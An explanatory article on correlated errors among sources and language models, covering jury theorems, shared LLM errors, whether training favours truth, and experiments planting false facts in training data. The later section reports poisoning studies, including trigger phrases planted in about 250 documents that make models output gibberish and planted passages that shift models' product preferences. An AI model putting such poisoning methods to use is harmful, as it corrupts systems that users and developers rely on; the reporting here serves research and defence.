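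Peleg and Zamir's proof of a similar result is short. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average, the probability that the majority fails to be right is at most

(variance of the group's average) / (p − ½)²

If the variance shrinks to zero as the group grows, so does the majority's error rate. But if ρ stays at 0.1 and p is 70%, the bound on the error rate never falls below 52.5%, so it guarantees almost nothing.

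Pivato extended the result to plurality votes and several other voting rules. He also proved that it holds when people influence each other through a social network, as long as the network is not too densely connected.

### Copying

Suppose everyone in a crowd copies one source on 30% of questions, and that source is right on 60% of them. The crowd is then wrong on 40% of those questions, or 12% of all questions, so its accuracy cannot exceed 88%, however many people join it.

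The same amount of copying does less harm if people copy on different questions. Suppose everyone in a large crowd, including its opinion leader, is right 70% of the time when answering alone. On each question, a random 20% of the crowd copies the leader. When the leader is wrong, the other 80% still answer independently, so the correct answer gets 0.8 × 70%, or 56%, of the votes and wins. If the whole crowd instead copies the leader on the same 20% of questions, it gets 30% of those wrong, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 94%.

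Scattered copying also becomes harmful when enough of the crowd does it. If 40% of the crowd copies a leader who is wrong, the correct answer gets only 0.6 × 70%, or 42%, of the votes. With that much copying, the majority always matches the leader and is right only 70% of the time. This happens once the share of copiers exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), which is about 29% for p = 70%.

People can also influence each other without a leader. According to Pivato, Berg and Ladha modelled this in the 1990s with an urn, and found that a large group influenced in this way is more reliable than an individual but does not approach certainty. For example, suppose an urn starts with seven balls marked "right" and three marked "wrong". Each person draws a ball, gives that answer and returns the ball with another of the same kind, so every answer makes the next person more likely to give the same one. Before anyone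 has answered, each person has a 70% chance of being right. The correlation between any two people is 1/11, and the majority of a very large crowd is right 91% of the time and wrong the other 9%, when early mistakes spread.

### Misconceptions and other common causes

Sources can also share errors without communicating. *Independent Opinions* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of jurors who judge a defendant more favourably in sunny weather. A secret ballot prevents the jurors from copying each other, but the weather still makes their votes correlated. More common causes of correlation include shared evidence, language and methods.

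Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that if people do not influence each other, their opinions become independent once all such common causes are held fixed. In the jury example, this means comparing only trials with the same evidence, weather and so on. But this makes it hard to defend the jury theorem's other assumption, that every member is right more often than wrong. Jurors may be right in most trials but are probably wrong in most trials where a lying witness seems honest. Holding more causes fixed therefore makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that people are competent in every case.

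They resolved this with a theorem that lets competence vary from case to case. It requires only that competence exceed one half by any amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. The majority then becomes more accurate as the group grows, but its accuracy approaches a limit equal to the share of cases in which circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer.

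For example, suppose sources are right 70% of the time on four fifths of all questions. On the remaining fifth, most people hold a misconception and sources are right only 30% of the time. The sources answer independently, and the table shows how often the majority is right:

| Number of sources | Ordinary questions | Misconception questions | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
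| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 70.2% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 79.0% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Overall accuracy improves from 62% to 80%, but the crowd becomes almost certain to be wrong on the misconceptions. The size of the majority can't be used to tell which answers are wrong, because in a large crowd about 70% of people agree on the false answer to a misconception question, the same share that agree on the true answer to an ordinary one.

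When sources have slightly less than a 50% chance of being right on many questions, their majority vote can be less accurate than a single source. Suppose each source is always right on 40% of questions and right 45% of the time on the remaining 60%. Each source is then right 67% of the time overall, but the majority vote of a very large crowd is wrong on almost all of the remaining 60%, so it is right only about 40% of the time.

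These examples also show the limits of the effective number of sources. In the table, the correlation between two sources comes entirely from the mixture of question types. It is the variance of competence across questions divided by the variance of a single answer:

(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4²) / (0.62 × 0.38) ≈ 0.11

An unlimited crowd is therefore worth about nine independent sources. The majority of nine independent sources with 62% accuracy would be right 77% of the time, close to the crowd's 80%. If sources are instead right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 55% on the other half, the correlation is higher, at 0.15, but a very large crowd gets every question right because most of its sources are right on each one.

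The effective number measures how much the average varies, but the same amount of variation can affect a vote differently. In one model analysed by Kaniovski (2008), positive correlation between jurors' votes lowers the jury's accuracy, and adding jurors can also lower accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size. He also found a family of cases in which correlation does not affect accuracy.

### Diversity, deliberation and unexpected popularity

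Choosing sources with different training, evidence and methods can reduce shared errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, diversity in jury theorems takes the form of independence between judgements. Correlation can even be negative, when one source tends to be right where another is wrong. Five sources with a correlation of −0.1 between each pair average out error about as well as eight independent ones. But diverse sources must still be competent, because adding a much less accurate one can lower the majority's accuracy.

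If some sources are copies, counting each group of copies once can also help. Suppose five sources are each right 70% of the time, but three of them always give the same answer. Those three decide every vote, so the majority is right 70% of the time. If they share one vote, there are three independent votes and the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Pivato reports that Owen made a similar argument in 1986 for indirect voting, as in an electoral college. Methods that group labellers with correlated answers use the same idea.

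Deliberation makes sources more alike, but it can still improve their answers. Suppose three jurors have each seen a different clue, and each clue independently points to the right verdict 70% of the time. If each juror votes according to their own clue, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they first share their clues and each follows the majority of the clues, they always agree, and each juror is right 78.4% of the time instead of 70%. The correlation between their errors rises from zero to one, but the group is as accurate as before.

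Anyone who later counts the three verdicts as independent will overestimate their reliability. Three independent jurors who were each 78.4% accurate would be right 98% of the time when they all agreed, but these three are still right only 78.4% of the time. Discussion can also spread a mistake, but Pivato proved that, under a standard model of deliberation, a large group that was reliable beforehand stays reliable if no individual has too much influence.

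Another method looks for the answer that is more popular than people predict. Everyone gives an answer and also estimates how many others will give each one. Suppose that 70% of people hold a misconception and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The other 30% know the truth, but also know how common the mistake is, and expect 70% to make it. On average, people predict that the false answer will get

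0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%

The wrong answer actually gets 70% of the votes. The correct answer gets 30% instead of the predicted 16%, so the method chooses it, although a majority vote would not. This works only if the people who know the truth also have a better idea of what others believe. It also requires people's predictions of how others will answer, which ordinary labels do not include.

### Shared errors across language models

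When language models supply the labels or answers, using models from several companies might seem to provide independent sources. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

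| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Expected if wrong answers were random | Measured average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Every pair of models on the HuggingFace leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. In the most extreme case that Kim and colleagues highlight, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

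Common origins explain only part of the agreement. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, pairs of models agreed on about 7 percentage points more of their shared errors if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more if they had the same architecture, after adjusting for other characteristics. On Helm, the same-company difference was only 2 points. That may be why Rozza and colleagues, with just nine models, found no more shared errors among related models than among unrelated ones.

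More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. On Helm, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 points more of their shared errors than two average models did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reported the same tendency. This may be because better models no longer make careless errors, so their remaining errors are mostly on misleading questions. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because when the key is wrong and both models are right, this measure counts them as making the same mistake.

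Models can agree on 60% of their errors without resembling each other in any special way. If one wrong option on each question attracted 75% of the wrong answers and the other two attracted 15% and 10%, models that chose independently would still agree on about 60% of their errors. The common cause would be the misleading question, like the lying witness. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of misleading questions from that of similarity between models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The method bases the expected agreement for each pair of models on how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. Agreement above that level indicates a similarity specific to the pair. Both kinds of agreement are equally harmful when the models' answers are put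 to a vote.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 without the questions whose answers might have been in the training data. If the three models' errors vary by the same amount, the formula makes them equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5, but the comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research. Some of the correlation may also come from the events themselves, since two forecasters who both sensibly give an event an 80% chance make the same error if it does not happen.

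A majority vote may gain little when models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to shared errors. Differences in accuracy probably contributed too, since a simple vote gives weak models as much influence as strong ones.

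At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them, but that no method can recover the answers without access to the correct ones. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. With four options per question, 15 models guessing independently would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is little evidence of knowledge. The failure of a majority vote also doesn't rule out other methods. In Rozza's test, weights estimated without the correct answers made a group of models slightly more accurate than its best member, even though the models shared many errors.

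## Whether training favours a true answer over an equally frequent false one

Many independent sources help by making the true answer the most common one. When a true answer and a false one are equally common, the loss is lowest if the model gives both the same probability, so frequency alone does not lead training to favour the true one. Some researchers have proposed that training can favour true answers for another reason, because they are easier to compress.

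### The compression argument

Compressing data means finding a shorter description that still contains all of it. Suppose a training set has 1,000 algebra problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one. The rules of algebra produce all the correct solutions, so the description only has to state those rules once. If someone made each wrong solution by picking at random from 16 possible errors, the description also has to record every pick, which takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits per problem, or 4,000 bits in total.

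If all the wrong solutions follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, the description states this rule once too, and the wrong solutions take up no more space than the correct ones.

A network has limited capacity and training time, so it may first learn whatever explains the most answers using the least of both. If so, training should favour a true rule over random errors, but not over an equally simple false rule.

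Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, writes the length of the description as

L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L(z) + Σᵢ L(aᵢ | source zᵢ)

T₁ is the true rule and T₂ is whatever produces the wrong answers. The third term records which of the two produced each answer, and the last term records the answers themselves. The last term is large when the errors are random and close to zero when they follow one false rule.

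However, a model can avoid storing random errors by giving each possible error a small probability. With unlimited data and capacity, it would still give half its probability to the true answer and half to the errors combined. Any preference for the truth therefore has to come from imperfect training. Giving the true answer 59% instead of 50% raises the loss by only about 0.02 bits per answer, so the loss does little to prevent such a preference.

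### Contradictory mathematics

Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. One problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct answer is 2x + 15. The version with a random error contains a plausible slip and gives 2x + 11. The version with a coherent error applies the false rule above, which gives 2x + 5, and the same rule is applied to every problem of that type.

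A second corpus contained only one solution per problem, and half of these solutions were correct. The main models had 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model.

An obvious test is to show the model a problem with its correct solution and one wrong solution, and count how often it rates the correct one as more probable. Krestnikov calls this pair accuracy. It is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model has no preference and gives the true answer 50% and each of ten possible errors 5%:

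| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair accuracy | 50% beats 5% on every problem | 100% |
| True answer's share against one error | 50 / (50 + 5) | 91% |
| True answer's share against all errors | 50 / (50 + 10 × 5) | 50% |

Only the last measure shows that the model has merely matched the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov calculated it by listing every wrong solution the error generator could produce for a problem and adding up their probabilities. Below, "share" means this measure, which has a neutral value of 50%.

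The first version of the paper, from March 2026, relied on pair accuracy. The current version withdraws three claims made in the first: that the preference for truth grows as the errors require a longer description, that this preference appears at every model size, and that coherent errors make models prefer the true answer less often than chance.

### Random errors and a single false rule

These are the results for random errors on both corpora, with the share for coherent errors on the second:

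| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors, main corpus | Share, random errors, main corpus | Share, random errors, second corpus | Share, coherent errors, second corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5M | 71.7% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12M | 84.1% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26M | 89.2% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86M | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

At 86 million parameters, the true answer is 9 points above neutral on the main corpus, whereas pair accuracy suggests 37 points. When the true answer is compared only with the one error that appears in the corpus, its share is 77.6%.

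A model that can't do the algebra spreads its probability over many wrong strings, so the low shares of the smaller models don't mean that they prefer errors. In a related experiment, Krestnikov trained models only on correct solutions, so their share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. The smaller models therefore show no preference for the truth on the main corpus, but they could have a slight one that the measure misses.

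With coherent errors, the true answer's share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being about half a character shorter on average. A shorter string tends to be more probable because the model has fewer characters to predict. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%, still slightly below 50%. Training did not filter out the false rule in either comparison.

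The false rules also did not have to agree with one another. In one test with the smallest model, addition always came out one too high and subtraction two too low. Pair accuracy was 49.0%, about the same as for a single consistent system. (Pair accuracy is a fair test here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer.)

When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions, the smallest model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were. A model that matched the frequencies exactly would have done so in every pair, so these figures also show how noisy the small model's estimates were.

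Random errors displaced the true answer less than their frequency would predict, and the gap grew as the errors became more common. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models with one, two or four random errors for every correct solution. If the models had matched these frequencies, the true answer's share would have been 50%, 33% and 20%. The measured shares were 56%, 45% and 36%.

Random errors have a second benefit for a user who sees only the model's most probable answer, because they divide the probability among many wrong answers. The correct answer can then be the most probable one even if training doesn't favour the truth. Krestnikov had the models write their own solutions to 500 problems, choosing the most probable character at each step. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% and models trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. There was a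 gap at every size, including sizes at which the share on the main corpus showed no preference for the truth.

### When the model can predict the error

A further experiment kept the list of possible errors fixed and varied how easily the model could predict which one would appear. The problems were multiplications, and the wrong answer was the right one plus an offset from a ten-entry table. The last digit of one of the numbers determined the offset. If the offset for the digit 3 were +7, for example, the wrong answer to 12 × 13 would always be 156 + 7 = 163.

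Krestnikov used larger models with a newer design, Qwen3, and tested them on new problems. The table gives the true answer's share among solutions of equal length:

| Errors in the training data | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Offset chosen by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
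| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

When two or three digits together decided the offset, the pattern was harder to learn, and the share at 474 million parameters rose to about 49%. In another version, the choice followed a fixed rule that depended on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned it. The share was then 54.8%, almost the same as for random errors.

The true answer's share of 43% may partly reflect confusion about the arithmetic, so it does not mean that the model preferred the false rule. At 474 million parameters, the true answer had about 65% when compared only with the wrong answer that the rule selected. The two averages together imply that the model gave roughly 43% to the true answer, a quarter to the selected wrong answer and a third to other wrong answers from the list. If it had fully learned the false rule, it would have given half to the selected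 answer and nothing to the other wrong answers. Krestnikov says that the saved data cannot distinguish confusion from a real shift towards the false rule. The models with random errors and those with predictable errors also trained on different problems, because of how the program generated the problems.

### Two failed tests of compression

If compression explains the preference for truth, errors that need a longer description should strengthen it. Krestnikov tested this in two ways.

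In the first test, each error came from one of several simple false rules, chosen at random for each problem. With N rules, recording the choice takes an extra log₂ N bits per wrong answer, so the true answer's share should rise with N. Going from two rules to ten raised pair accuracy from 79.1% to 90.1%, but the share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The models had only 3.5 million parameters, which weakens this evidence against compression. At that size, even fully random errors produce no measurable preference, and the measure reads too low.

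The second test is more informative because it included models with 86 million parameters, where the measure is accurate. A single false rule stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, so its description grew longer while remaining a fixed rule:

| Constants in the false rule | Share against the one error in the corpus | Share against all errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
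| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

The middle column rises because the model becomes less and less able to predict which wrong answer will appear, so it spreads its probability over more wrong answers. The last column shows that this does not help the true answer, so the rise is weaker support for compression than it appears to be.

The first row is the one exception to the finding that training doesn't filter out a false rule when there is only one. The only possible wrong answer is almost exactly as long as the correct one, yet the correct answer has more than half of the probability. Its share was higher in the two smallest models, at about 63%. Krestnikov doesn't establish which property of this rule causes the exception.

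Compression may explain why training favours true answers over random errors, but these experiments didn't measure compression. Predictability explains more of the results, including why errors that follow a fixed rule too complicated to learn have the same effect as random ones.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, who has published the code and the results of individual runs. Its models learned only formal mathematics, except in tests on Wikipedia passages with names swapped, where models again did not filter out consistent substitutions. The largest models trained for less than one pass through the data, and most of their conditions had only two runs. The preference against random errors may depend on the type of network. On the multiplication problems, the older GPT-2 design gave a share of 45.5% at 86 million parameters and 51.2% at 413 million, while Qwen3 gave 56.8% at close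 to the larger size. The failure to filter out a false rule is better supported, since it held for both designs and at every size, apart from the one exception.

### Other experiments on corrupted arithmetic

Independent studies support the part of the compression argument that concerns random errors. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock (for example, 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97). They trained on half of all possible sums and replaced 35% of the answers with random ones.

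Without any regularisation, a network memorised all the wrong answers and still got nearly every new sum right. Memorising an error for one sum did not spoil its answers to others, unlike in Nakkiran and Bansal's interpolating image networks. Doshi and colleagues found the reason in the hidden units. Some had periodic weights, which is how such a network represents the rule, while others had irregular weights. When the irregular units were removed, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers but still followed the rule.

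With weight decay at a suitable strength, the network first fitted all the training answers and later dropped the wrong ones, and its training accuracy fell from 100% to about 65%. It then gave the true answer even to sums it had seen only with a wrong answer. This comes closer to demonstrating the compression argument than either of Krestnikov's tests, because weight decay penalises storing exceptions. But 65% of the training answers also followed the true rule, while each particular error accounted for less than 1%. The experiment did not include a false rule as simple and as common as the true one.

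Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the answers wrong. At 80%, the networks got most new sums wrong. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each hidden unit's weights, accuracy on new sums was nearly perfect. The networks had learned the rule, but the weights that stored the errors were masking it. With 112 possible wrong answers, the true one was still about 28 times as common as any particular error, so the networks had a strong signal to learn from.

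Recovering the rule this way requires knowing in advance that it takes the form of waves. A more general method, which ranks hidden units by how strongly they can affect the output, improved accuracy much less. Liu and Lu also found that their networks learned the wrong answers slightly earlier than the correct ones, the reverse of what Arpit and colleagues had seen with images. They used the whole training set for every step, and they think this gives each wrong answer a stronger effect on the weights at the start. They saw the same order on MNIST, so whether networks learn patterns before individual errors may depend on how they are trained.

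Errors inside a worked solution matter in a different way, because later steps build on earlier ones. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) fine-tuned a language model with 410 million parameters on 20,000 worked examples of arithmetic. In one version, they wrote out the correct working and then changed random digits in it. The model learned addition perfectly even with 70% of the digits corrupted in every example, and failed only at 90%. (If a changed digit always differs from the original, the digits stop carrying information at exactly 90%.) Without the working, accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the share of corrupted examples rose.

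In another version, Havrilla and Iyer introduced the errors during the calculation, so each mistake carried through to all the later steps. This did much more damage, even at lower error rates. They suggest that a model can normally check a step against several earlier ones, but not when those earlier steps all contain the same mistake. The rest of the solution is then consistent with the mistake, which therefore acts like a small shared error.

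### How a model can represent truth

Researchers can often tell from a language model's internal activity whether a statement is true. This is surprising if training does not favour true answers over equally common false ones, but two studies offer explanations that don't require training to favour the truth.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on equations, each labelled with the name of its source. Every operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. In one dataset, two sources nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each source was truthful about different operators.

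Joshi and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its next answer would be true, and tested it on operators it had not seen. The classifier worked well with the first dataset and less well with the second. So the model could represent truthfulness in general only when truthful sources formed a recognisable group. This resembles the third view of noisy labels, in which a learner works out who is reliable. But the model had learned only that there were two groups, because chance had decided which meanings were true and nothing in the equations marked either group as honest.

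Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed the names of the sources. Each training example contained two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with their nationality. Usually both were correct, and otherwise both answers were random. A model that notices an error in the first fact can therefore predict the second one better, by being less confident in the answer it has memorised. Their simplest model does this in three steps:

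1. It recalls the answer that usually goes with the first subject, and compares it with the answer in the text.
2. If the two match, they largely cancel out and leave a shorter vector. If they don't, the vector is longer.
3. The network rescales all vectors to the same length. This magnifies what remains after a match, so the model predicts the second answer with more confidence.

With 99% of the examples correct, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear classifier could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500. The delay is understandable because knowing whether an example is true saves at most 0.08 bits when errors are this rare, compared with a full bit when half of the examples are false.

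Real text has some of this structure. Annotators marked whether each event in a collection of news articles had happened, and two events from the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as chance would predict. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on statements about which languages people speak. After two false statements, the probability of the correct answer in the next statement was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true statements from false ones tended to raise that probability again.

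In the training experiments, however, "true" meant the answer that usually appears with a subject, and the false answers were random. The mechanism compares a statement with what the model has memorised. If most of the training text gave the same wrong capital for a country, the model would memorise that capital, and the mechanism would mark the correct one as false.

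## What happens when false facts are put into training text

Krestnikov trained his models on equal numbers of true and false answers. On the web the numbers are seldom equal, and a false claim may appear in a few thousand documents among billions. Researchers measure the effect of such documents by adding known falsehoods to a language model's training text and then testing the model. Some train the model from scratch on this text, while others train a finished model further on the falsehoods. Further training takes far less computing, but it is a different test, because the finished model has already learned the true answer and the falsehoods usually make up a much larger share of the new text.

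### A phrase that no other text contradicts

A few hundred documents can be enough to change how a large model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered through the training text. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model that had learned the pattern would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

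The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

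The result with 250 documents may not extend to every fact, because the trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text. Gibberish therefore follows it every time, however much clean text there is. In label-noise terms, all the labels for that input are wrong, and the model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern.

A contested fact is different because the training text also contains correct answers. Suppose 10,000 documents name the right capital of a country and 250 name a wrong one, so that 2.4% are false. If the training text and the number of correct documents both double, but the false documents stay at 250, the false share falls to 1.2%. The effect may therefore depend on the share of false answers among the texts that answer the same question. For the trigger phrase, that share stays at 100% in a corpus of any size. Anthropic, which had researchers on the study, cautions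 that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### False claims in training from scratch

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted claims without any trigger. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of which came from invented dialogues. In these, a user asked which of two products was better, or which of two rivers was longer, and the assistant always favoured the same one, which was the wrong answer in the 50 factual comparisons.

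The researchers then trained the models to act as chatbots. They used new questions to check whether each model assigned the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite. Models trained on the planted dialogues did so consistently more often than models that were not. One 7-billion-parameter model still produced the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

A share of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens. Divided among 50 factual and 50 product comparisons, that is at least a million tokens for each, probably far more than the rest of the text contained on the same comparison. So a large majority of the texts that answered the question probably gave the false answer.

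Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, varied the amount. They trained models of five sizes on text with short planted passages that favoured one of two rival companies, and repeated this for three pairs of companies. Their measure was how often a model preferred the favoured company in 20 new comparisons, minus the same figure for a clean model of equal size. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant 20 times as much planted text for the largest model as for the smallest. The table arranges some of their results by the amount of planted text, which follows from these figures:

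| Planted text (tokens) | Share of training text | Parameters | Shift towards the favoured company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26,000 | 0.001% | 65M | 3.0 points |
| 104,000 | 0.001% | 260M | 6.5 points |
| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65M | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 0.001% | 709M | 11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 0.001% | 1.3B | 11.2 points |
| 600,000 | 0.01% | 150M | 16.0 points |
| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65M | 18.6 points |
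| 2.8 million | 0.01% | 709M | 17.6 points |
| 52 million | 0.1% | 1.3B | 19.0 points |

The shift closely follows the amount of planted text and levels off at about 20 points. The third and fourth rows have almost equal amounts of planted text and similar shifts, although the planted text's share of the corpus differs by a factor of ten. This agrees with Souly's result, perhaps for the same reason. Little other text is likely to cover these exact comparisons, so a larger corpus hardly dilutes the planted passages.

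Fine-tuning the models on clean chat data removed much of the effect. At the highest dose, the shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. Zhang and Rando's team reported that such preferences persist, but they counted any measurable difference from a clean model as persistence, so 2.6 points might qualify. The two teams also used different planted text and chat training, so their results are hard to compare directly.

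Medical misinformation is a harder test, because much ordinary text contradicts it. Alber, Yang and colleagues studied it in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles. The dataset they altered, The Pile, includes medical literature from PubMed. In its own account of the research, NYU Langone calls the added risk of medical harm significant.

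An increase of 4.8% does not mean that the false claims became the model's usual answer. A model whose output follows the frequencies in its training text will write slightly more falsehoods when the text contains slightly more of them, as the second view predicts. Testing a single dose of false articles in a corpus of one size also cannot show whether the outcome depends on the number of false articles or on their ratio to true ones.

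### Ratio and number in further training

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the ratio directly. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on text that consisted entirely of statements about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Each fact had a true and a false version, written in many styles. The amount of training stayed the same while the false share changed:

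| False share of the statements | Answers that matched the false version |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Between 25% and 35% of answers typically matched neither version. Among the rest, about 10% were false at the lowest ratio and a little over 40% at an even split, so the answers roughly followed the mixture in the text. But some facts changed much more easily than others, and a model's preference tended to flip abruptly after a long period of stability. An average near 40% could therefore come from some facts having flipped and others not, rather than from the model sampling between the two versions of each fact.

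Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. This is surprising, because one might expect facts that appear often in the original training text to be harder to change.

The preference for the false answer did not always depend on changes throughout the network. When Churina and colleagues replaced the altered model's internal activity at certain layers with that of an unaltered model, the true answer was preferred again in up to 56.8% of cases. This does not prove that the altered model retained the true answer, because the replacement activity carried information from a model that still had it.

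When the amount of training is fixed, adding false statements also reduces the number of true ones, so this design cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Researchers could separate them by keeping the number of false documents fixed and varying only the number of true documents about the same fact.

None of these experiments did that. Souly's group varied the amount of clean text, but that text was unrelated to the trigger. The results are consistent with the idea that the ratio among relevant texts decides the outcome once there are enough examples to learn from, but they do not test it directly.

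### Learning which sources to trust

The number of documents would matter less if a model could tell which ones were reliable. Dawid and Skene's method needs a record of who gave each label. Web text often contains similar clues about its source, such as the name of a site or its writing style. A language model could use these clues in two different ways.

Suppose an encyclopaedia gives the length of a river as 300 km and a gossip site gives it as 500 km. A model that has learned to treat the encyclopaedia as more reliable will answer "300 km" to a plain question written in neither source's style. A model that has only learned to imitate both sources will write "300 km" in an encyclopaedia article and "500 km" in a gossip column, and its answer to the plain question will depend on which source the question resembles more. Training rewards imitation directly because it lowers the loss on both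 kinds of document, but it does not reward relying on the encyclopaedia in the same way.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, designed an experiment that can tell them apart:

1. Fine-tune a model on definitions of invented names, together with questions and answers about those names. Each definition carries one of two meaningless markers. Definitions with the first marker agree with the answers, and definitions with the second do not.
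2. Train the model on definitions of new names, with the same markers but no questions.
3. Ask about the new names without any marker.

The model's answers followed the new definitions more often when the definitions carried the first marker. The marker changed how much the model learned from a document. Imitation cannot explain the difference, because the questions had no marker to imitate.

But "reliable" in this experiment means only that a source agrees with other text in the training data. If many sites repeat a false claim, the site that started it will look reliable too. Judging labellers by agreement fails in the same way when they share a mistake.

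In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) examined how many facts a model can store when its training text also contains junk. The junk made useful facts harder to learn, but adding the source's name to the useful text recovered much of the loss. A source's name can therefore help a model memorise the right documents. The experiment did not test how a model chooses between contradictory claims, because the junk did not contradict the useful facts.

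*Formality is Favored* (2024) studies training text that contains contradictory claims, and reports that models tend to prefer the version in formal text. This preference may help accuracy when careful writers also write formally, but it would help a false claim just as much if the claim appeared in text that read like a journal article.

Joshi and colleagues call recognisable groups of similar writers "personas". A model learns something closer to imitation from them. It should give true answers, even on unfamiliar subjects, when a prompt resembles the writing of a truthful group and, by the same reasoning, false answers when the prompt resembles that of an unreliable one.

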